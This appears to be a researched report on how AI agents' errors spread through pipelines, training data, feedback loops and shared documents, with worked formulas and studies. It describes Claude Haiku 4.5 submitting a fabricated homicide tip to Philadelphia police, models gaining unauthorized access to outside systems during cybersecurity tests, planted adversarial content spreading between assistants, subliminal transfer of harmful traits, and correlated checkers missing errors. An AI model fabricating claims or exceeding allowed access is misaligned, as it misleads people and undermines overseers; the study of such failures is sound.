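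Version records greatly helped Cline deal with the aftermath. It compared every release since 21 December with its source code or release workflow logs and found no other unauthorized release. Affected users still had to uninstall openclaw themselves, because updating Cline did not remove it. Cline also removed its issue-sorting agents, and Barnes's argument leaves out this kind of reduction in agents' authority. New releases carry a signed record of the commit and workflow run that produced them. Such records cover less of an agent's own setup. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed 47 delivery platforms and found none that by default records a verifiable fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tools and settings together.

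### Amazon's disputed outages

Press reports in early 2026 linked several Amazon outages to AI, but Amazon has published only short replies that lack the detail needed to trace a change step by step. The first dispute was over a December 2025 interruption to a tool that customers use to track cloud costs. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

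The second dispute concerned Amazon's retail site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the phrase before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved a tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far. The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because they may cover different periods and "AI-assisted" is broader than "AI-written". If Amazon's version is right, the error came from an old document and reached the website through an agent and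 a person, without any agent-written code.

### How safe pipelines are

A pipeline is arguably the safest route an agent's output can take. Each change has a recorded author and a list of edited lines, the tests run every time, and a team can restore an earlier version. The sales summary in the shared folder had none of these safeguards. The measurements are also fairly reassuring: in popular open-source projects, confirmed fixes and bug-fix changes affected only a few percent of agent code, one or two percentage points more than for human code. Nobody can calculate such a rate for the files in a typical company's shared folders.

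But the protection covers only changes that go through the pipeline, which the Cline release bypassed. It is also weaker when an agent can edit the tests, or when a change is merged in half an hour with no review comments. These studies mostly cover public projects with an established following, and a small company's internal code may have fewer tests and reviewers.

Pipelines can also spread an error faster than a folder does. The forecasting agent had to find the sales summary, whereas the commission calculator and the tax program installed version 2.4 automatically. A pipeline is good at catching errors that crash a program, because almost any test will reveal them. But losing half of a split delivery produces a plausible number. One split order in the tax program's test data would have exposed the mistake, but the agent had no reason to suggest adding one because it had no information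 that the tax program existed.

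## Agent output as training data for later models

Someone could list the programs that install version 2.4 of the furniture company's order code. But the code may also end up in the training data of a future coding model, and there is no such list of the programs it affects that way. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a large body of text well. If enough of that text is code that leaves out the second half of split deliveries, the model becomes more likely to write code with the same fault. The weights don't record which examples led to the fault, and restoring an older version of the order code doesn't change a model already trained on version 2.4.

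### Routes into a training set

The most direct route is the coding tool itself. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained models on data from personal accounts for Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* lists prompts, outputs, code snippets, file names and repository structures among the data. GitHub may share them with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model developers. Business accounts are exempt. GitHub explains in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it doesn't train on private repositories as stored, but that interaction data may come from somebody working in one. So if a programmer at the furniture company uses a personal account, the company's code can be collected for training under a setting that the company doesn't control. Washington State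 University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prevents this by barring personal plans from its code unless training is off and the user has written approval.

People also publish agents' logs on purpose. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) invites users to upload session logs from three coding agents as they are, and mentions building training data as one use. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* asks for sessions from open-source work, removes user names and secrets, and puts the rest in an openly licensed dataset. Donors know what they are sharing but not who will train on it. A log may also preserve mistakes that the agent corrected in the finished code.

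Published pages enter training data through Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers start from. Developers then reuse one another's finished datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers relied on the cleaning and filtering already done by the creators of their datasets, and added a copyright filter. An agent's output can therefore pass through several organizations before a model learns from it, and the agent's operator may not have dealt with any of them.

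### How much is machine-written, and what filters remove

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

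These figures cover the raw crawl, most of which developers discard. No comparable figure seems to be public for the finished training set of a leading model. The filters developers use don't target machine-written text in particular. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, describes a blocklist of web addresses, a language filter, and rules about the form of the text, such as a limit on capitalized words. These rules removed 76 percent of the pool, and the language filter removed another 2.5 percent. A fluent article written by an agent would pass all of these filters.

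Many developers also rank pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained to recognize good text. Such a classifier could favor machine-written pages. *Gaperon* (2025) describes one whose examples of good text included model-written instructions. The paper's experiments tested whether classifiers favor pages that resemble the test questions used to evaluate models, but not whether they favor machine-written text, so that preference is only a plausible guess.

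Filtering by authorship is harder. One of Visokay's detectors caught only 15 percent of the machine-written text in a test that covered several languages besides English. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that proposed remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels. A developer who picks up agents' output in a web crawl usually meets none of these conditions.

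### Loss of variety in the simplest case

Repeated training on model output tends to erase whatever is rare. An example with a single quantity shows why. Suppose real delivery times follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. A "model" is a bell curve fitted to n sampled values by maximum likelihood, which means it is the curve under which the sample is most probable. Its mean m is the sample's average, and its variance v is the sample's average squared distance from m.

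1. Measured from the true mean μ, the squared distances in the sample average σ² in expectation.
2. The fit measures them from m instead, which is always at the center of the sample. This makes v smaller than the average squared distance from μ, by exactly (m − μ)².
3. Since m averages n independent values, (m − μ)² has an expected value of σ²/n.
4. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore σ² − σ²/n, or σ²(1 − 1/n).

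The next model trains on n values drawn from this curve, so the same steps apply with v in place of σ². After k generations the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^k. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each generation, and about 37 percent of the original remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, the same loss takes 10,000 generations.

The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance, which is less than the average because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up. The mean also drifts, because each generation centers its curve on the previous sample. After 100 generations, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) away from μ. Separate runs therefore narrow around different values, much as different streamers survived each time Druck and Smith repeated their simulation.

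Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even if the shrinkage in step 4 is corrected by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of many such factors usually shrinks. For example, a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. The average stays constant because the variance grows enormously in rare runs.

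Rare categories can vanish faster. If 1 order in 200 is a split delivery, a sample of 100 orders has a 61 percent chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample with none cannot learn about split deliveries, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare cases. In the late stage, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They tested this by fine-tuning a small language model, OPT-125m, which means training the existing model further on a smaller dataset, in this case Wikipedia text. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next, for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model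 responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's data replaced what came before. On the web, old pages mostly stay where they are when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and had each generation write as many new stories as the original set contained. Error on held-out stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones. It stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to the pile. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so what mattered was keeping the first dataset, whoever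 wrote it.)

They also worked out the error exactly for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data:

| Training data for generation n | Error, relative to the first model's | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output, same amount each time | n | 100 |
| Only the previous model's output, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
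| The original data plus all output so far | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

In the last row, the data added in round i make up 1/i of the data accumulated so far, so their noise moves the fit only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error. These additions never total more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. In the middle row, the error grows slowly but without limit, so using more purely synthetic data does not make up for losing the original data.

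Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In the regression case, 100 rounds of natural data would have cut the error to a hundredth of the first model's, so the error with the accumulated data is more than 160 times larger. Keeping the original data stops the models from deteriorating much, but the data added later does not improve them.

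Gerstgrasser's image models still got slowly worse under accumulation and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes a 2025 proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that the quality of the first model also matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of model common in image generation, and found that 10 percent fresh real data per round was too little to stop the output from drifting. Ten percent had nearly sufficed for Shumailov, so probably no single percentage is safe for every kind of model.

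### Synthetic data used on purpose

Developers also train on model-written text because it helps. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text, including web text that a small model had rewritten in a clearer style or as questions and answers. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style chapters that the small model wrote from scratch did noticeably worse, in a pattern that Kang and colleagues consider consistent with model collapse. The experiments covered only one generation of training, and the researchers noted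 that catastrophic failures from recursive training were not yet widespread.

The rewritten pages took their content from real pages, which may be why they did better than the invented textbooks. Other methods bring in outside information through checking. In each round, the method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates many candidate questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified source then answers them. The new material is added to all the earlier verified data, and training restarts from the same base model.

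A developer who deliberately trains on synthetic data knows what share of the data is synthetic and which model wrote it, and can train a second model without it for comparison. Nobody has chosen or checked the agent logs and articles that arrive in a web crawl, and developers can only guess what share of the data they make up. A carefully made synthetic dataset can also become undeclared if someone reposts it without its description, since the next developer may take it for ordinary text.

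### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's output can also pass on that model's traits to a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded the 23 to 38 percent of answers that were in the wrong format and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that this student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Traits also passed to students through code and written-out math reasoning, and a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies passed those on through numbers.

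Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activity. This slightly changes everything the model writes, including number sequences. A copy of the model trained on those sequences learns a similar vector, which makes it love owls too. A different base model represents owls differently, so training on the same sequences doesn't move it toward that preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the learned vector from students, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

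Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13 percent with an empty one, compared with 9 percent before training.

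*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer when all the weights were trained. It also reports transfer between different models, though this was far weaker. Among students that shared the teacher's base model, 97 percent had a stronger preference after training than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their random starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent exceeded every control student, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The models were very small, and the strongest transfer between different ones often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. A shared base model therefore seems to matter a great deal but does not seem strictly necessary.

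A trait can also persist through several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls down ten generations, each a fresh copy of the same model trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 56 percent and the tenth in 21 percent. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90 percent of the previous one's effect. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so a developer who tested only its answers in that setting would have missed the trait, which still showed in measurements of the model's internal activity. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable data, so the trait might fade sooner in other chains.

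Other 2026 experiments found further kinds of transfer between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes pick up a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) transferred traits through the scores one model gave another's answers, though only in some of the 48 combinations tested. More generally, Gisler and colleagues found that training data can pass careful content screening and still change a model's behavior.

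Teacher and student models can easily meet the condition of sharing a base by accident. A company that trains the next version of its model on logs from agents running the current one may be using the same base for both, and many firms build on the same few open models. But the students in these experiments learned from one teacher at a time, while an ordinary training set mixes the output of many models and people. Vo and colleagues list the effect of mixing as an open question, since a trait might become too diluted to matter or several sources might reinforce it.

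## When effects grow, fade or level off

Whether an effect grows depends on how much it strengthens or weakens at each hop, how many readers each output has, and whether the effect ever gets back to its source. When the furniture company's forecasting agent projected a trend from a miscounted week, the excess more than doubled in one hop. The slant that ten online comments gave to a chain of agents lost about half its strength over two hops.

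### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an agent does a job in 50 steps and gets each step right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so nearly two-thirds of runs contain at least one mistake.

Correcting mistakes makes a large difference. Catching and repairing half of them raises the effective success rate of each step to 99 percent, and 61 percent of runs then end without an error. Catching and repairing nine in ten raises the share of error-free runs to 90 percent. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do well at programming partly because errors surface quickly, whereas long-range planning has no known best answer to check against, so early errors compound over later steps.

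The 36 percent also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few runs, more than 36 percent of runs will be flawless.

### Gain per hop and number of readers

The calculation above counts mistakes but doesn't measure their size. The gain per hop, g, is the share of an effect that survives one hop. With g = 0.7 and one reader per output, an excess of 200 chairs shrinks to 140 after one hop, 98 after two and 34 after five, which is 17 percent of the original. The 0.7 is only illustrative, but it roughly matches Hsu's chains.

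Two different patterns of copying can produce the same average error. Each reader might pass on 70 percent of the error, so that the forecast after five hops is always 34 chairs too high. Or each reader might have a 70 percent chance of copying the whole error and otherwise remove it. The forecast after five hops is then 200 chairs too high about one time in six and correct the rest of the time. The second pattern may be worse for a company that can absorb 34 spare chairs but not 200.

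Now let m be the number of readers per output, each of whom produces an output of its own. With two readers per output there are 32 outputs at the fifth hop. Each carries 17 percent of the original effect, so together they carry 5.4 times as much. In general the total after n hops is (m × g)^n times the original:

| Readers per output | g = 0.3 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.7 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
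| 1 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.6 | 41 | 143 |

*Total effect at the fifth hop, as a multiple of the original*

If each output has m readers and each reader passes on a fraction g of the error, the total error fades when m × g is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The total can grow even while each copy of the error is smaller than the one before it. With 20 readers per output, the total holds steady when each reader removes 95 percent of the error.

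Whether the total matters depends on how readers use the forecasts. If each of the 32 forecasts leads to a separate order, the company buys more than a thousand surplus chairs, but if one purchasing program averages them, the surplus is 34.

Some experiments have found gains below 1. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model revising the earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27 over three models, so 64 percent of it remained. Between one model and the next, 55 percent of tracked claims became more accurate or less risky, and only 7 percent got worse. However, the revisions also removed or overcorrected another 15 percent, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

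Some of that fall may come from which model went last rather than from correction. Llama 3's average score over all its answers is identical to the score for the third position, so it apparently always went last. A model that generally makes fewer unsupported claims than the others would lower the final score even if it ignored the earlier answers.

### Feedback loops

The loop gain, L, is the size of an effect after one full trip around a feedback loop, divided by its size before the trip. It is the product of the gains of all the hops in the loop. An effect can therefore shrink over the whole loop even if one hop amplifies it. The trend projection multiplied the excess by 2.2, but if the remaining hops together pass on 40 percent, L is 0.88 and the excess shrinks with each trip.

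A one-time error fades in such a loop. A constant error, which the source adds again every round, levels off instead. Suppose the summary agent counts 10 chairs too many every week, and 90 percent of the previous week's excess comes back through the loop. The excess is 10 chairs in the first week, 19 in the second and 27 in the third. It stops rising at the level x where the new error e plus the returning part adds up to x itself:

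x = e + Lx, so x = e / (1 − L)

With L = 0.9 the excess settles at 100 chairs, ten times the weekly error. With L = 0.5 it would settle at 20, and with L = 0.99 at 1,000. At L = 1 it keeps rising by 10 chairs every week. Above 1 it grows faster each week until something outside the formula, such as a full warehouse, stops it.

The excess can take a long time to level off. With L = 0.9, it is only 41 chairs after five weeks and takes 22 weeks to reach 90. By then the figure hardly changes from week to week, and a manager may take it for the normal level of sales.

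Jamshidi and colleagues derive the same formula for a one-way chain in which every agent adds its own error. If each agent passes on 70 percent of the error it receives and adds 30 extra chairs of its own, the count in a long chain levels off at 100 chairs too many. The final count can therefore be wrong even though each agent's error fades along the chain.

L can also be negative, as it is for the purchasing program that subtracts unsold stock. At L = −0.5, a weekly error of 10 chairs settles at about 7. If L is below −1, the program overcorrects by more each time, and the orders swing between too many and too few.

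### Several agents reading each other

Real networks have many overlapping loops. Suppose two forecasting agents, for different regions, reread their own notes and each other's every day. Each agent's error is half its own error from the day before plus 60 percent of the other's. If one agent starts 100 chairs too high and the other starts with no error, their errors are 50 and 60 the next day, then 61 and 60. The total grows from 100 to 110 to 121, although no single influence passes on more than 60 percent of an error.

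A matrix records these influences in a table, with a row for each reader and a column for each writer. Whatever errors the agents start with, repeated rounds usually bring them into a fixed pattern, which in this example is an equal split. Each further round then multiplies every error by the same factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1.1 here. This eigenvalue plays the same role for a network as L does for a single loop. If it is below 1, one-time errors fade and constant errors level off, and if it is above 1, errors grow.

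The eigenvalue describes long-run behavior, so it can miss earlier damage. In a one-way chain where no agent rereads its own notes, the eigenvalue is zero because every error eventually leaves the chain. Two trend-projecting agents in a row would still multiply an error by almost five.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of this kind, showing which agents read which, to model how a single false claim spreads through a team. The spread rate is the chance that an agent accepts the claim after reading one message that contains it. The correction rate is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. In the model, a claim that few agents hold at first will spread if the spread rate times the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds the correction rate. For five agents who all read each other, that eigenvalue is 4, so the claim spreads if the spread rate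 is more than a quarter of the correction rate.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four network shapes, the correction rate never exceeded 2.5 percent per round, and between 82 and 100 percent of agents ended up relying on the claim. This result is much bleaker than Jamshidi's, but the tasks differed. The models in Jamshidi's chains were improving answers on well-known subjects, while Xie's agents kept reusing one another's messages.

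A single gain for a whole system may be too crude. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent in six kinds of workflow responded to errors, then combined the responses along the connections. Their predictions of which setups would react most strongly had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured order, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.04 to 0.27 for predictions from one overall number. But when the combined method predicted the size of the reactions, its average error was only slightly smaller than that of the simpler methods. It also requires a complete map of which agent reads what.

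### Why shared models weaken checking

A reader who catches errors lowers g, but only if the reader doesn't make the same mistakes as the writer. Yu, Lu and colleagues found that giving the same bad input to every agent in a workflow lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with roughly 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. When only one agent is wrong, the others can outvote or correct it.

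Agents can also share errors without sharing an input, because their models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

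Models from the same developer agreed on more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from the tests, since good models would tend to choose the same tempting wrong option, or give the same correct answer that a faulty answer key would mark wrong. When models share an error because the wrong option is tempting, they are still less likely to catch it in each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

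Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, the share that both accept is 0.5 percent when their errors are independent, and up to 5 percent when the first model also makes all of the second's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, using a signal inside the models that tracks whether they treat a claim as true. If the two models' errors had that correlation, both would accept 2.2 percent of false claims, over four times the rate for independent errors.

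The better model lets through 5 percent of the other's errors in the independent case and 22 percent in the correlated one, so the gain g is 0.05 and 0.22 respectively. If every output has ten such readers, correlation raises m × g from 0.5 to 2.2, and the effect grows instead of fading.

Choosing a checker from another model family helps little, if at all. It lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the signal was read in a different way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The individual models' accuracy mattered more. These pairs judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text written by another.

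Adding more checkers has limits because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but majority voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

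### When agents respond to the average

Agents may also adjust to what the others are doing on the whole, as pricing agents do when they watch a public price list. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this for a large group of agents. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. In their model, the harm from agent k has three parts:

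hₖ = aₖJ + λ × (average harm from the other agents) + ξₖ

J is a common shock, such as a bad update to a model that all the agents use, and aₖ is agent k's exposure to it. ξₖ is agent k's individual error, which is independent of the other agents' errors. The responsiveness λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the others' average behavior that each agent adds to its own. Each agent is assumed to respond equally to all the others and in proportion to their average behavior.

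Averaging the equation over all the agents puts the group's average harm on both sides. Solving for it gives:

average harm = (average of aₖJ + average of ξₖ) / (1 − λ)

This is the feedback-loop formula with λ in place of L. At λ = 0.5, the average harm is double what it would be if the agents ignored each other. As the number of agents grows, their individual errors average out to a constant, but the common shock does not. A constant λ therefore amplifies shared risk that already exists but does not create it.

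Average harm can rise if agents follow each other more closely under stress. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, there is no common shock, but λ, which measures how closely agents follow each other, rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in bad ones, and the average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38 (in arbitrary units). Agents built on entirely different models would have this problem too.

The idea that λ rises under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models playing traders followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals. Models explicitly instructed to maximize profit were more likely to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. So λ seems to depend partly on the operator's instructions, but the experiment did not test what happens under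 stress.

### Spread through shared documents

The closest thing to a measurement of spread through undeclared channels is a simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) of groups of people who each have an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants cannot contact each other, so content can pass between them only in documents that their users exchange. The researchers planted adversarial content in a few documents and tracked its spread.

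In the largest simulations, with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps, the content reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 77 to 100 percent with three other models. The longest chains were eight hops long. Early on, each affected assistant passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which corresponds to m × g above 1. This average fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

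Nagaraj and Lee give a standard equation for where such growth stops. In a large, randomly connected group where each affected agent at first reaches β others, a spread that takes off ends up affecting a share S of the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). This share is 42 percent for β = 1.3 and 82 percent for β = 2.1. The simulated spread went somewhat further, perhaps because it began from three documents in a small group.

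Transmission was very uneven, which the averages don't show. Just over half of the affected assistants passed the content to no other assistant, while the most prolific fifth accounted for 69 percent of transmissions. One document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly accounted for 22 of the 30 affected assistants in its run. Low exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. Assistants that read an affected document adopted the content 69 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 percent of the documents read by unaffected assistants carried it.

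These figures are a poor guide to how far an ordinary mistake would travel, because the researchers had refined the content until it spread, the main setup restored it between hops, and the large networks were built so that it would neither die out at once nor trivially reach everyone. In smaller simulations with a different model and no restoration, only 21 percent of assistants received the content in a form that could spread further, compared with 32 to 73 percent in the main tests. A wrong sales figure would have no such help, but it is the kind of thing a later document would quote anyway.

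### What nobody has measured

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and call fitting the model to real deployments the central open problem. The same gap affects the simpler formulas. No published study appears to have measured any of these quantities in an organization's everyday use of agents:

- the number of readers an agent's output has, including the ones nobody recorded
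- the gain per hop for ordinary mistakes that travel through files, as opposed to errors that researchers planted in a known handoff
- the loop gain of any real business process that includes agents
- how strongly agents' errors correlate in daily work, since the available figures come from test questions and prepared claims
- how closely agents follow each other, and whether they do so more under stress

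Rough guesses at the gains aren't good enough, because small differences near the threshold change the results a lot. With two readers per output, a gain of 0.4 shrinks an effect to about a third of its original size after five hops, while a gain of 0.6 makes it about two and a half times as large. A loop gain of 0.8 multiplies a constant error by 5, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. A company that knew its gains only to within 10 or 20 percentage points often couldn't tell whether its errors were fading or growing.

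## Why effects escape notice and how to trace them

These quantities remain unmeasured partly because most of the effects are hard to see. An agent's logs usually cover only what happens inside its owner's systems. The artifact it leaves behind shows little about how it was made, and the people who run the agent often don't know who read it. Engineers have methods for each of these problems, but all of them have gaps. All three problems arose when an Anthropic model filled in a single web form in July 2026.

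### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

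The police learned of the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which Bot Mutiny puts at two months, "unacceptable". Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the tip with other unintended actions, such as accessing data that required a fee, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic also shut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

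The tip probably did little harm because it was marked as spam and went no further. But since no detective read it, the police also lost their most likely chance to discover the problem. A detective who read the tip might have wasted time on it, but might also have noticed that something was wrong. The spam mark doesn't show that anyone recognized the text as machine-written.

The police had the tip but didn't know that a model had written it. Anthropic had the record of what its model did, but had to find one form submission among a vast number of records.

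### Records that stop at the company boundary

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described this split in *Visibility into AI Agents*, an early proposal for keeping track of deployed agents. A deployer can generally see everything its agent outputs, whereas the owner of a website or tool sees only what arrives there. The paper assesses three measures:

- An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's requests that shows an agent sent them and, in some versions, which agent. It covers more than a watermark, which marks text, images or audio, because it also applies to actions such as submitting a form.
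- Real-time monitoring lets the deployer or the service flag an action as it happens and step in.
- Activity logs, kept by both sides, record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that somebody can later work out who did what.

In Philadelphia, an identifier could have shown the police site that an agent was submitting the form. The site could have rejected or labeled the tip, and the police could have asked Anthropic about it in July. But an identifier works only if the agent's requests carry it and the receiving site checks for it. Work is also hard to trace when agents start other agents. Chan and colleagues noted that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a new one, so the original agent's log may omit much of the work. They called for more study of these measures before anyone adopted them.

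A more recent approach links the logs of separate programs by giving every entry for one piece of work the same identifier. The linked entries are called a trace. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, using software from their employer, Redpanda. In their example, one agent looks for market news, another recommends trades and a third places the orders. Redpanda's software adds the identifier to each message that passes through it. The resulting trace runs from the initial search to the broker's confirmation and includes any human approval. The agents, the client data and the brokerage service are all outside Redpanda's platform, so the trace crosses boundaries where ordinary logs would stop.

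This works because all the traffic goes through Redpanda's gateways. A shared folder can break the trace. At the furniture company, the sales agent's trace would end when it saved the summary, and the forecasting agent would start a new one when it opened the file. The two would connect only if the folder stored the sales agent's identifier with the file and the forecasting agent's software read it. Between companies, someone would also have to persuade the other company to keep the identifier. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions that no single organization's controls can reach.

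### Finding an event in the logs

A complete log is useful only if somebody finds the relevant entry. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an agent for the search to save time, and that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

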